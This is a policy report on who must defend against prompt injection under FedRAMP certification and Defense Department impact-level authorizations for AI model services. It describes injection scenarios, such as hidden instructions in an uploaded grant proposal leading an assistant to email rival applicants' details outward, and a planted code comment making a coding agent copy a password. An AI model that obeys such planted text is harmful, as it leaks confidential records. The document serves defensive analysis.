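# Who is responsible for prompt injection defences under FedRAMP and Defense Department cloud authorizations

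## Cloud authorization, inherited controls and prompt injection

United States federal agencies build assistants and agents on commercial language models, which they mostly use as cloud services. A company hosts the model, and the agency's software sends it text and gets text back. Two government programs vet these services before agencies entrust them with federal data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) serves the whole government, and the Defense Department runs an additional program that builds on FedRAMP.

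Both schemes now cover AI products. In November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete FedRAMP's newer, faster process at the grade closest to the old "Moderate". MeriTalk reported that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined the Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform on 31 August 2026. More than 1.7 million people had used the platform since its launch the previous December.

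Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. FedRAMP dates from 2011, when agencies mainly wanted to rent computing infrastructure and nobody had this attack in mind. Who has to defend against it today depends partly on what federal officials approve, and on what evidence.

### The authority to operate

Before an agency runs an information system, one of its officials has to formally accept the risk. This acceptance is called an authority to operate (ATO), and the person who signs it is the authorizing official. The duty comes from Circular A-130, a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to FedRAMP's *Common Questions About Sponsoring Authorization*, the circular requires agencies to authorize each system individually and accept its risk explicitly. An assistant that searches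 an agency's case files is such a system, or part of one, even if the agency wrote very little of the software.

Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, agencies must still complete the ATO process for any federal information system that uses a certified cloud service. FedRAMP warns in its guidance, "Do not simply ATO a cloud service offering itself!", which suggests that some agencies had been signing ATOs for the cloud product alone. The authorizing official is supposed to authorize the agency's own system and treat the cloud product as an external service. The official accepts the risk of that particular use, including the information processed, the configuration selected and the integrations enabled.

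### Controls and where they come from

Officials judge that risk largely by controls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogues these in Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The publication defines a control as a description of a safeguard or protective capability that an organization selects to meet its security requirements. It groups controls into 20 families, including access control, incident response and supply chain risk management.

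Many controls contain blanks to be filled in with specific values. AU-4, for instance, requires an organization to allocate enough storage for its audit records, but lets the organization set how long it must keep them. Assessors test the system against the completed control, so whether it passes depends partly on the values chosen. FedRAMP used to set many of these values for cloud providers, but its 2026 rules leave most of them to the providers, as FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains.

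An agency does not have to build every control itself. NIST distinguishes three arrangements.

An **inherited control** protects a system, but someone else built it, runs it and had it assessed. NIST calls a control that several systems can inherit a "common" control. The locks on a data centre are an example, since guidance from the Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) makes cloud providers responsible for the physical security of their data centres. An agency official who relies on those locks never visits the building, and depends on the provider's description of them and an assessor's check.

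A **hybrid control** has an inherited part and a part specific to the system. Account management is usually a hybrid control. The provider supplies the sign-in page, the roles and the means of disabling an account, while the agency assigns the roles and closes the accounts of people who leave. A former employee can still log in if the provider's means of disabling accounts fails or the agency doesn't use it.

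A **system-specific control** is the responsibility of the system's owner and authorizing official alone. Testing the agency's own application code is an example, since no provider has seen that code.

NIST cautions that a hybrid control can introduce risk when it is unclear who implements and maintains each part. It also cautions that a control's wording does not show which arrangement applies, because that depends on the technology and on how the organization has assigned the work. The same control may be the provider's job in one system and the agency's in another. Providers therefore publish a customer responsibility matrix, a table that shows, for each control, what the provider does and what the customer must do.

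How much an agency inherits also depends on the kind of service it buys. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) wrote for defence programmes, explains the split. With rented infrastructure, the provider secures the physical hardware and the customer secures the operating systems, applications and network devices above it. On a platform, the provider also secures the operating system, and the customer keeps control of the applications it deploys. With finished software, the provider secures the application as well, and the customer sets the policy for using it.

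An agency that calls a hosted model from its own program is closest to the platform case. It inherits protection for the servers that run the model but must secure its own program. An agency that buys a finished chat assistant starts closer to the software case, but its situation resembles that case less once staff connect the assistant to mailboxes and databases.

### What FedRAMP and the Defense Department approve

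FedRAMP exists so that agencies don't each have to inspect the same cloud service from scratch. OMB founded the programme in 2011, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the General Services Administration runs it. Young (2024), then OMB's director, wrote in the memorandum *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* that the programme's purpose is to increase agencies' adoption and secure use of commercial cloud services through reusable assessments. The provider presents a defined product, called a cloud service offering. An assessor examines it, and the evidence goes into a package that any agency can consult.

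The FedRAMP director signs the authorization on the "program" path. On the older "agency" path, a sponsoring agency's authorizing official signs first, and FedRAMP then reviews and approves. Every other agency that wants the service still has to issue an authorization to operate (ATO) for its own system.

By law, an agency must presume that the assessment in the package is adequate for its own ATO at the matching level of sensitivity. Young noted that agency heads remain legally responsible for security despite this presumption, and that an agency can overcome it by showing a "demonstrable need" for more or a serious deficiency in the package. Under the current rules, an agency may ask a certified provider general questions, but it may require materials beyond what FedRAMP requires only if the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies the programme. An agency would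 have to follow this procedure to insist on seeing a provider's injection test results if FedRAMP did not already require them.

The Defense Department adds its own approval, the provisional authorization, which DISA grants to a cloud service at one of several impact levels based on the data's sensitivity. According to the DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023), a defence organization first selects a service that DISA has authorized at the right level, then grants an ATO for the system it builds on that service.

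DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) describes two signatures. The first concerns the risk of the service. An independent assessor tests the service, reusing FedRAMP evidence where it can, a joint team from DISA and the sponsoring organization validates the results, and DISA's authorizing official signs. The second signature, the ATO, concerns the risk to the mission. An authorizing official in the army, navy or other component concerned grants it to the mission owner, the defence organization that builds or runs the system. Before signing, the component's official is supposed to decide whether the scope of the earlier testing was adequate for this system, and to arrange more testing with the provider and assessor if it was not.

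### Old and new FedRAMP terms

In June 2026, FedRAMP replaced "authorization" with "certification" to distinguish its approval of a product from an agency's authorization of a system. According to FedRAMP, far too many people inside and outside government had wrongly believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" was a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole federal government. That misunderstanding bears directly on prompt injection. Defense Department documents still use the old vocabulary, as do most contracts and product pages.

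| Older term | Term since June 2026 | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | FedRAMP certification | The approval of a provider's cloud service offering |
| Low, Moderate, High | Class B, Class C, Class D | The grade of assurance the offering supplies |
| (no equivalent) | Class A | An entry grade for providers working towards a higher class |
| System security plan | Certification package overview and security decision record | The provider's account of its security decisions |
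| Continuous monitoring | Ongoing certification | What the provider must keep doing to stay certified |
| Third-party assessment organization (3PAO) | Independent assessor | The firm that tests the offering |
| Plan of action and milestones | List of accepted weaknesses | Known flaws the provider has not fixed |

This report follows the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* in matching Classes B, C and D one for one with the old levels. FedRAMP's official definitions (2026) describe only a scale from minimal assurance at Class A to significant assurance at Class D. Agencies keep several of the old terms for their own systems. They still rate each system Low, Moderate or High, write a system security plan for it and monitor it continuously, so one ATO file can properly contain both old and new terms.

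FedRAMP also has two certification types. Rev5, the older one, relies mainly on documented plans, while 20x relies mainly on measured outcomes. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and new Rev5 applications end on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028, so agencies will rely on both types for some time.

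### Prompt injection

A language model takes in one stream of text, which the application around it assembles from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, any documents the application has retrieved, and the results of any tools it has run. Markers show where each piece begins, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's. This training works most of the time, but it does not enforce a separation the way a database does when it accepts a command and its data through separate channels. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore work as an instruction if it resembles one closely enough.

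In **direct prompt injection**, the attacker is the person typing. A member of the public might use deception or repeated attempts to make an agency's benefits chatbot disregard the operator's rules or disclose its system prompt. The damage is usually limited to what that person's session can access. It can be greater when the application has broader access rights than the user, for example when one shared account can read every claimant's file.

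In **indirect prompt injection**, the attacker places hostile text in material that the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a document. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly, and the person using it is an innocent employee.

Suppose an agency builds an AI assistant for the officers who review grant applications. It can open submitted files, search the agency's records and send email. An applicant uploads a proposal that contains instructions for the model, perhaps in type too small or pale for a person to notice. When an officer asks for a summary, the assistant's software copies the whole proposal, including those instructions, into the model's input. The model may then follow the instructions by looking up rival applicants and emailing their details to an outside address.

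Ordinary security measures can all work correctly while this happens. The officer has logged in properly, the assistant has permission to search records, encryption protects the connection to the provider, and the servers have the latest patches. An assessor who checked each of these would find nothing wrong.

Without the email tool, the same passage can still distort the summary, which could matter a good deal to the other applicants, but the assistant no longer has an obvious way to send the records out. If the search is limited to the one application under review, there is little left to steal. If the assistant keeps both tools but the officer must approve each outgoing message, the attack also has to get past the officer, who may not be paying attention. All these versions use the same model but differ in the application layer, which is everything built around the model: the system prompt,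 retrieval, data connections, tools, permissions and the handling of output.

Providers can also lower the chance that the attack succeeds in any of these versions, by training their models to resist planted instructions or by screening the input for them. An agency that rents a model cannot retrain it. Some providers also sell assistants with email and file connections built in, which makes them responsible for part of the application layer.

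The approvals only partly follow this division. A FedRAMP certification or a provisional authorization covers the provider's service. Much of the damage from injection arises in what the agency connects to that service, and the ATO for those connections relies partly on controls the agency inherits and did not test. The question is whether the provider or the agency has to build the defences against injection, and who has to check that they work once the connections are in place.

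## What a FedRAMP certification of a model service covers

A cloud provider decides which parts of its product to submit for certification by applying FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026). It must include every component that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. Together, these components make up the cloud service offering. The company's other products are outside it, even if they have the same brand name.

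The test has applied to new 20x certifications since July 2026 and will apply to new Rev5 certifications from 1 January 2027. Providers that already hold a certification must follow it from their first assessment after that date. FedRAMP wants the boundary narrow enough that assessors don't spend time on components that don't affect security.

### Working out the scope

The provider first lists the components that pass the test, then documents how information flows through them and how sensitive it is. For a model service, this means tracing a prompt from the agency to the model and the response back, including any log that keeps a copy. A careful account would also show where outside text, such as a web page, reaches the model. But FedRAMP does not ask the provider to mark which flows carry such text, even though an agency worried about indirect injection would most want to know this.

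If a service depends on a third-party resource, such as another company's service, and that resource passes the same test, the provider must document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, and how it limits possible harm to federal data. A company that sells an assistant built on another firm's model would have to do this for the model, but the other firm does not necessarily need its own certification. Product pages on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalogue of offerings, have listed certified and uncertified third-party resources separately since 2 November 2026, according to FedRAMP's log of website changes (FedRAMP, 2026).

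Metadata falls within the scope if it passes the test too. A log of which officer asked about which case probably would.

FedRAMP excludes any software that the provider delivers separately for installation on agency systems and does not operate under shared responsibility. Its examples are agents, application clients and mobile apps that the provider does not fully manage. "Agents" here probably means the small management programs that IT departments install on their machines, but an AI coding agent running on an employee's laptop fits the description just as well. A provider may describe excluded products in a supplement to its package if it clearly marks them as separate from the certified offering.

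### The parts of an assistant

The table applies the test to the parts of a typical assistant, such as the one for grant officers described earlier.

| Component | In the provider's assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint, the address to which software sends text for the model | Yes | It handles everything the agency sends |
| Safety filters that the provider runs | Yes | They read the agency's prompts and the model's replies |
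| Connector that the provider builds and hosts, for example to a mailbox | Yes, if the certified offering includes it | It carries federal data |
| Desktop or command-line client | Usually not | The agency installs it on its own machines |
| Tool that the agency builds, for example a search of its grant files | No | It belongs to the agency's system, which needs its own ATO |

Connectors need the most care, because a provider may sell one commercially but leave it out of the government version. When OpenAI (2026) announced its approval in April, it directed agencies to a package that sets out the assessment scope, the supported features and the expected division of responsibility. It also promised to narrow the gap between its FedRAMP and commercial products. An agency that reads about a connector on a product page has to check the package to find out whether an assessor examined it. Even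 if one did, the assessment covered only the provider's side of the connection. The agency still chooses which mailboxes to link and what the assistant may do in them.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that agencies would soon be able to use the app for Codex, its coding agent, with the account management and back-end infrastructure of its FedRAMP environment. Under the general test, the assessment would cover the servers but probably not the client app. If a comment planted in a code file made the agent copy a password from the laptop it runs on, the model that followed the instruction would be in a certified service, but the theft would happen on a machine that no FedRAMP assessor was supposed to examine.

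The model itself is in scope, both because it handles an agency's records and because it can affect their confidentiality if a planted instruction can make it disclose them. The scope determines which components an assessor examines, but not which attacks the assessor tries on them.

### What an assessor examines

Under FedRAMP's guidance on performing assessments, assessors verify that the provider implemented what it documented and validate that the implementation produces the intended result. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives the example of a firewall, where the provider first verifies that the rules for blocking traffic are in place, then validates that they block it. The assessor has to check both at a technical level and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone.

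This standard is demanding, but it applies to the measures a provider cites as meeting FedRAMP's requirements. Suppose a provider runs a filter that screens retrieved documents for planted instructions. If the provider cites the filter as its way of meeting a control on input validation, the assessor must confirm that the filter exists and works. The assessor has no clear duty to test the filter if the provider doesn't connect it to any FedRAMP requirement.

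The requirements depend on the certification type. Rev5 certification uses NIST's controls. The 2023 baseline had 410 controls for High, now Class D, and 323 for Moderate, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, though the 2026 rules may have changed the totals. A Class D assessment must include about a hundred controls that FedRAMP names every year. The provider may spread the others over three years, although FedRAMP prefers that every assessment include them all. Each assessment must also include any control that failed the previous one.

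Several controls on the yearly list are relevant to prompt injection, including least privilege (AC-6), validation of the information that enters a system (SI-10), penetration testing by an independent team, and red-team exercises, in which testers imitate an attacker. AC-4, which governs where information may flow within and between systems, is one of the most relevant controls because prompt injection can lead an assistant to email records to a stranger. It is not on the yearly list, so an assessor may go up to three years without assessing it.

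Under 20x, the assessor works from key security indicators, which are short statements of results that the provider should be able to demonstrate. The assessor reviews all of them every year. FedRAMP (2026) requires a Class C provider to check each indicator by at least two automated methods and to supply at least six months of results. A Class D provider must use at least four methods and supply at least 18 months of results. A new service without that much history must already have a way to collect the results.

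One indicator is that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". A provider might demonstrate this with a program that regularly compares every account's permissions with an approved list. That gives an agency much more recent evidence than a paragraph written a year ago. However, this check would still pass during an attack like the one on the grant office, where the assistant's permissions were all correct.

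More than 150 other rules apply to providers in addition to the 20x indicators, according to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which accompanied a preview of the new rules in May. Most of the rules described here for scope, documents and vulnerability detection apply to both 20x and Rev5.

### What the requirements contain on prompt injection

None of the 46 indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) refers to AI, language models, prompts or injection. They cover subjects such as staff training, backups, logging, encryption and network traffic. The closest ones, apart from least privilege, concern keeping the attack surface small, limiting inbound and outbound network traffic, and building security into software development. FedRAMP links all three to SI-10, the control on input validation.

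FedRAMP cut the list from 60 indicators to 46 this year without removing anything about AI. It moved ten indicators into its other rules, combined four on training into one, and merged one on multifactor authentication into another.

Similarly, no Rev5 control in the Class B or Class C baseline, or on Class D's yearly list, has a title that refers to AI, language models or prompts. FedRAMP used to attach its own guidance to many controls, and that guidance might have included a requirement about model behaviour. But FedRAMP announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that it was removing nearly all such guidance, because the guidance had encouraged providers to follow older, government-specific practices.

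The most natural place to look for injection tests is the penetration testing control, CA-8. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces it with blanks for how often to test and which systems or components to test, and the provider fills in both. FedRAMP adds only that penetration testing is part of vulnerability detection and is subject to the same rules.

The related controls leave similar choices to the provider:

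- For red-team exercises, which Classes C and D require, the provider defines the exercises. It could include one in which testers plant instructions in a document that the model will read, but it does not have to.
- For specialized assessments, which only Class D requires, the provider selects from a menu that includes malicious user testing and data leakage assessment. Either could cover injection. A provider that selected performance and load testing would also comply.

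CA-8 refers to a broad vulnerability detection rule, which appears in FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026). The rule requires providers to look for weaknesses using appropriate techniques, including penetration testing, bug bounties and threat intelligence. FedRAMP adds that the duty is not limited to traditional scanning, and criticizes its own earlier guidance for concentrating on catalogued software flaws and leaving other weaknesses unaddressed. Prompt injection is such a weakness on any ordinary reading, but the rule does not name it.

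FedRAMP generally describes results and lets providers choose the means, so the absence of prompt injection from its indicators doesn't mean it regards the problem as someone else's. The indicators don't name SQL injection either, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, yet penetration testers routinely look for it. But two model services can hold the same class even if one provider commissioned a thorough prompt injection exercise and the other did none. An agency would have to read the package to tell them apart.

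### The documents an agency receives

For years, the customer responsibility matrix was the most important document for an agency building on a cloud service. The agency could copy the matrix's rows into its own security plan as a list of tasks.

FedRAMP is now replacing the matrix. In its June notice, FedRAMP set out three main documents for the new certification package.

| New document | What it replaces | What an agency learns from it |
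|---|---|---|
| Certification Package Overview | Most of the system security plan | What the offering is and where its boundary lies |
| Security Decision Record | The control descriptions and the assessment report | How the provider meets each requirement and what the assessor found |
| Secure Configuration Guide | The customer responsibility matrix | How to set up and use the service securely |

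The Security Decision Record is the best place to look for evidence about prompt injection. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires a Rev5 provider to summarize each control briefly, including the values it chose for the control's blanks, the mechanisms it uses, and the results of independent verification and validation. The provider must also state whether the control is fully implemented, partly implemented, planned, met in another way or not applicable, and whether it inherits any protection from another cloud service. An agency can check the entry on red-team exercises to see which ones the provider defined. If none of them involved hostile text, the agency knows not to rely on the certification for protection against prompt injection.

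For each indicator, a 20x provider either writes comparable summaries or explains why it has no measures and what risk this creates for customers. Class C providers also supply daily figures for up to a year, where they have them. FedRAMP has not yet decided what else Class D providers must supply.

The summaries are supposed to be short, so the record is easier to read than the old security plans but may leave out details an engineer would need. For example, an agency that read "We conduct an annual red-team exercise covering AI features" would learn very little about what the testers tried or how often they succeeded.

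FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) has a narrower purpose than the matrix. It requires instructions for the top-level administrator accounts, from first access to decommissioning, and an explanation of the security settings that only those accounts can change. It recommends, but does not require, explanations of the settings available to other privileged accounts. It does not specifically require coverage of system prompts, tools, retrieved documents or connectors.

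The guide may still cover some of these. If only a top-level administrator can switch on a mailbox connector for the whole agency, and the switch affects security, the provider has to explain it, but not if ordinary staff can connect their own mailboxes. The guide won't help much with a program the agency wrote itself, because the important settings are in the agency's own code. With a matrix organized by control, the provider at least had to say something about the customer's share of each control. FedRAMP has recognized the need to divide responsibilities clearly and said in June that it would work with agencies on standard baselines that do so.

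For a while, many packages will contain a new configuration guide alongside an old security plan and matrix. The guide became mandatory in March 2026, with a grace period that ended on 1 July, but existing Rev5 providers do not need a Security Decision Record until their first assessment after 1 August 2027.

### Two routes to approval

A model can reach agencies as one more service inside a cloud that already holds a certification. Microsoft did this with Azure OpenAI, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. As of October 2025, Microsoft lists it among the audited services for both its public and its government clouds. The lists have a separate column for each approval, such as FedRAMP High or a Defense Department impact level, and an agency should check the one it needs. Amazon Bedrock similarly offers models from several companies inside Amazon's cloud.

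With this route, the agency often has the surrounding services already, and the company that made the model does not need its own certification. The agency still has to check each service it plans to use, because approval for one does not establish approval for the others. Microsoft's list for its government cloud has separate entries for Azure OpenAI, the filtering service Azure AI Content Safety, and Copilot Studio, a product for building assistants. An assistant that used all three would depend on all three entries.

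An AI company can instead have its own product certified. OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had reached 20x Moderate, so agencies can use a finished assistant and also call the models from their own software. Perplexity received Class C certification in the autumn. Will reported that it allows the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture to use Perplexity Enterprise and the company's API Platform.

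Perplexity advertises live web search within the certified environment, so anyone can try to plant instructions for the model by publishing a web page. In the grant office, the hostile text came in through an application that the agency had built, but here the provider's own product fetches it and the agency may have built nothing. The search feature should meet FedRAMP's scope test, so the assessor should have examined it, but against the same 46 indicators as any other cloud product.

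Providers also add features between assessments. OpenAI plans to add more through FedRAMP's process for significant changes. Under the new rules, providers generally notify FedRAMP of such changes instead of requesting approval, as they did before. Agencies can therefore get new tools sooner, but a connector may be in use for some months before an independent assessor looks at it.

At the beginning of November 2026, the main offerings stood as follows.

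| Offering | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Own certification, 20x | Class C, under the full 2026 rules |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API Platform | Own certification, 20x | Class C, from the pilot |
| Google's Gemini for Government | Own certification, 20x | Class B, from the pilot |
| Anthropic's products | Own certification, 20x | In process |
| Azure OpenAI | Service within Microsoft Azure | On Azure's list of audited services; Azure holds FedRAMP High (now Class D) |

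Pilot certifications date from before the June rules. The Marketplace has labelled them separately since 21 October so that agencies can tell them from full certifications. Will counted 12 pilot certifications at Class B and about 14 at Class C, and reported that nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process.

Nobody held a 20x certification at Class D. In October, FedRAMP was still asking for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot, and Elevate Consult says Rev5 with an agency sponsor is the only way to reach that class for now. An agency that needs a model service at the old High level must therefore use the Rev5 route, which in practice has favoured the large clouds.

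### How FedRAMP chose AI services to fast-track

FedRAMP has also moved some AI products up the queue. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritize conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to meet five criteria:

1. It offers enterprise features such as single sign-on, role-based access and real-time analytics.
2. It keeps customers' data separate and protected, and nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
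3. At least five large agencies want it, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through the General Services Administration's main contract schedule.
5. It can meet the requirements for 20x within two months.

None of these criteria concerns prompt injection or how a model behaves when it reads hostile text. The criterion on data comes closest, but it is meant to keep one customer's information from reaching another through training. An injected instruction can send data out of the agency without any training. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

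A provider that met the criteria got a faster process and extra help from FedRAMP but still had to pass the assessment, so the missing criterion matters less than a missing control would. However, this was the only time FedRAMP wrote conditions specifically for AI products under its current approach, and they covered demand, purchasing and data handling.

An earlier FedRAMP draft, the *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (January 2024), would have had providers report their models' scores on public benchmarks of common sense, reading comprehension and programming. These benchmarks measured capability, and none tested resistance to planted instructions. FedRAMP took down the framework's web page in January 2025, after the new administration revoked the executive order behind it.

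The draft also stated that FedRAMP's authorization process considered the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, while agencies remained responsible for judging how well a product worked. Prompt injection can fall under either responsibility, depending on its effect. In the grant office, an agency might well treat a distorted summary as a matter of product quality, but emailing out a rival's details is a breach of confidentiality, which FedRAMP exists to help prevent.

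## What Defense Department impact-level authorizations add

The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP's assessments and adds requirements that depend on how sensitive the data is. Its four impact levels are IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6. The requirements come from the Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide, which DISA now publishes as two guides, one for mission owners and one for providers. The provider guide, *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), defines the levels and contains most of the added requirements.

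### The four impact levels

| Level | Data it admits | FedRAMP baseline | Other customers on the same cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some unclassified information of low sensitivity | Moderate (now Class C) | Anyone |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Moderate | Mostly government bodies and their contractors |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | High (now Class D) | Federal bodies |
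| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, plus controls for classified systems | Federal bodies, on dedicated infrastructure |

CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, such as many personnel records. National security systems include those used for intelligence and military command.

At IL2, DISA assesses nothing beyond FedRAMP. Any service with FedRAMP approval at Moderate or above qualifies automatically, without a written provisional authorization. A military base that runs a public chatbot at IL2 therefore has only whatever evidence the FedRAMP package contains about the provider's injection defences.

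Impact levels reflect how much harm would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked the data, not how far to trust the text that enters the system. A contractor's proposal can go into an IL5 assistant alongside sensitive plans, and IL5 would still be the correct level if the proposal contained planted instructions.

### What the higher levels require

Above IL2, DISA adds controls and tightens some of FedRAMP's values, an approach it calls FedRAMP+. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*, which cites an older edition of the guide, counts ten controls at IL5 beyond the FedRAMP High baseline. The current edition has an appendix with more than two dozen entries, some of which only adjust a value. One, for example, requires an administrator's account to be locked after three failed login attempts.

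Most of the additions concern where data is and who can reach the infrastructure.

| Addition | What the provider must do | Bearing on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Keep customers apart, by strong virtual barriers at IL4 and physically from non-federal customers at IL5 and IL6 | None if the hostile text is in the mission owner's own files |
| Location | Keep the data under US jurisdiction | None |
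| Personnel | Limit access to US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" at IL4 and IL5, and to citizens at IL6, with background checks | May deter an insider from planting text, but not an outsider |
| Sign-in | Accept the department's smart cards | Identifies the user, but not whoever wrote the document the model reads |
| Supply chain | Plan how to keep out counterfeit or malicious components | Might catch a tampered model, but not a planted document |
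| Incident reporting | Report within an hour of confirming a reportable incident | Can limit the damage once somebody notices the attack |

DISA's guide is inconsistent about separation at IL5. One passage allows logical separation from unclassified infrastructure outside the department, while another requires physical separation from non-federal customers. DISA says it is reviewing the second passage. Neither version would affect the contractor's proposal, because an employee uploads it into the correct customer's space.

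A few other requirements have more bearing on injection.

At IL4 and above, traffic between the department's network and a commercial cloud normally passes through a cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring devices that mainly protects the department's network from the cloud. The access point might stop an assistant from sending data to an unusual destination. But commercial clouds with an IL4 or IL5 authorization also have their own internet connections, so stolen records might never cross it. DISA states that the access point does not protect the application in the cloud. Mission owners who control what they build there "must provide for the protection of their application and virtual network enclave". Where they lack that control, as with most finished software, the provider is responsible.

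Email from the internet to a mission owner's IL4 or IL5 mail server must pass through a departmental gateway. The guide describes email protection as removing malicious content and filtering spam. A planted instruction can be an ordinary English sentence with no malware, so a gateway that scans for malware would probably let it through.

IL6 offers more practical protection. An IL6 cloud is closed, and users reach it through the department's Secret network, so a stranger can't simply email the assistant or receive its replies. Hostile text would have to come from an insider or in a file transferred from a less secure network. This makes an attack harder whether or not the model resists planted instructions.

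At IL5 and IL6, a control on "mobile code" requires email and document programs to ask the user before running code embedded in a file. This is the guide's closest precedent for indirect prompt injection, because a malicious macro also arrives inside a document that somebody opens for another reason. However, the control applies only to code, and a language model can follow instructions written in plain prose. A mission owner could apply the same idea by making an assistant ask the user before it sends anything.

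The department may also conduct penetration tests on any IL6 service at any time, in coordination with the provider. Its testers could include prompt injection, but the guide doesn't require them to. At every level, the teams that defend mission owners' systems must watch for attacks on their applications, and the guide gives SQL injection as an example. Prompt injection falls under the same duty, but a team that monitors database queries won't necessarily notice an assistant misusing a tool it is allowed to use.

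### From provisional authorization to ATO

For impact level 4 (IL4) and above, a Defense Department component must sponsor a cloud service before the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) will consider it for a provisional authorization. DISA calls its approval a "provisional or partial risk acceptance", so the component still has to address the risk to the mission in its own authorization to operate (ATO).

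On a platform, the ATO covers "Application(s) implemented by the Mission Owner on top of the CSO", where CSO means the cloud service offering. If a navy office writes an assistant that calls a hosted model, the navy's ATO therefore covers the assistant's system prompt, retrieval and tools. With finished software, the mission owner is responsible only for what it manages, such as user accounts, and for its policies on using the product. DISA acknowledges that some platforms are nearly bare infrastructure and others nearly complete applications. An assistant that lets customers add their own tools is similarly hard to classify as a platform or finished software.

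The mission owner also has several duties before and after the ATO:

- It reviews the authorization documents to learn which risks it will inherit.
- If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds a safeguard or asks the provider for one, and writes any additional safeguard into the contract.
- It makes sure that a cyber defence team is assigned to the system and has funding.
- It assesses how the provider's planned changes would affect its own system.

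A mission owner worried about prompt injection could use the second of these duties to get a filter or a restriction on tools. But someone would first have to recognize the risk, which the documents may not mention.

A company that builds an assistant on another firm's authorized cloud inherits many controls from it but still needs its own provisional authorization. DISA requires this because the application itself has to meet many of the same requirements. Azure OpenAI's IL5 approval therefore doesn't extend to an assistant built on it.

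### How model services gained approval

DISA grants a provisional authorization to a specific offering, not to the company that provides it. Its glossary also uses "offering" for an optional part of a larger service, such as one database program on a platform. So companies have been able to announce approvals for quite different things.

Azure OpenAI gained approval as a service, at IL4 and IL5 in 2024 and at IL6 in 2025. Amazon announced its latest approvals by model family. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (25 June 2026) listed all three families as approved at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. The approval applies within Bedrock in Amazon's US government regions, so a Defense Department unit that downloaded the open GPT OSS model and ran it on its own server could not rely on that approval.

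AWS also advertised "zero operator access", meaning that its staff can't access the data while the models run. This helps protect against a dishonest employee, but not against prompt injection in a document that the customer sends to the model.

According to Salesforce's *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* (2026), its full portfolio of agents, data tools and apps has IL5 authorization. The company suggests that the department use the agents for logistics, training recruits and helping military families with paperwork. Because Salesforce supplies much of the application layer, DISA's assessment should cover more of the tools than it does for a bare model.

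| What the company announced | Example | What the mission owner still has to secure |
|---|---|---|
| A model service | Azure OpenAI | The program that calls the service, with its data and tools |
| Model families within a service | GPT, GPT OSS and Nemotron on Bedrock | The program that calls the model, with its data and tools |
| A finished agent product | Salesforce's agents | Accounts, connected records and the tasks it gives the agents |

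Providers generally bring new features under an existing authorization through change control. They must give the department 30 days' notice of a significant change, which DISA describes as one likely to affect the system's security. An assessor tests the service after the change, and DISA can revoke the authorization if the provider makes an unapproved change that affects risk.

A new mailbox connector would probably count as a significant change. A new version of an approved model is harder to classify, because the servers and encryption may stay the same while the model responds differently to planted instructions. AWS named its model families without listing versions, so a mission owner should check which versions the approval covers.

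### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, which was available to more than three million civilian and military personnel. Kelly (2026) announced an addition called Agent Designer on 10 March in *Gemini for Government*.

In June, the navy decided to adopt GenAI.mil for controlled unclassified information (Edwards, 2026, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*). Gemini for Government has a FedRAMP 20x certification at Class B, well below the High baseline that IL5 requires. Its use at IL5 must therefore rest on other evidence, presumably a separate assessment of the product or of the Google cloud it runs on.

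Agent Designer lets people build agents without writing code. *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), says these agents can carry out multi-step tasks and use data from various sources. Users can share them with their teams "for immediate deployment". One suggested use is turning images that contain controlled unclassified information (CUI) into memos.

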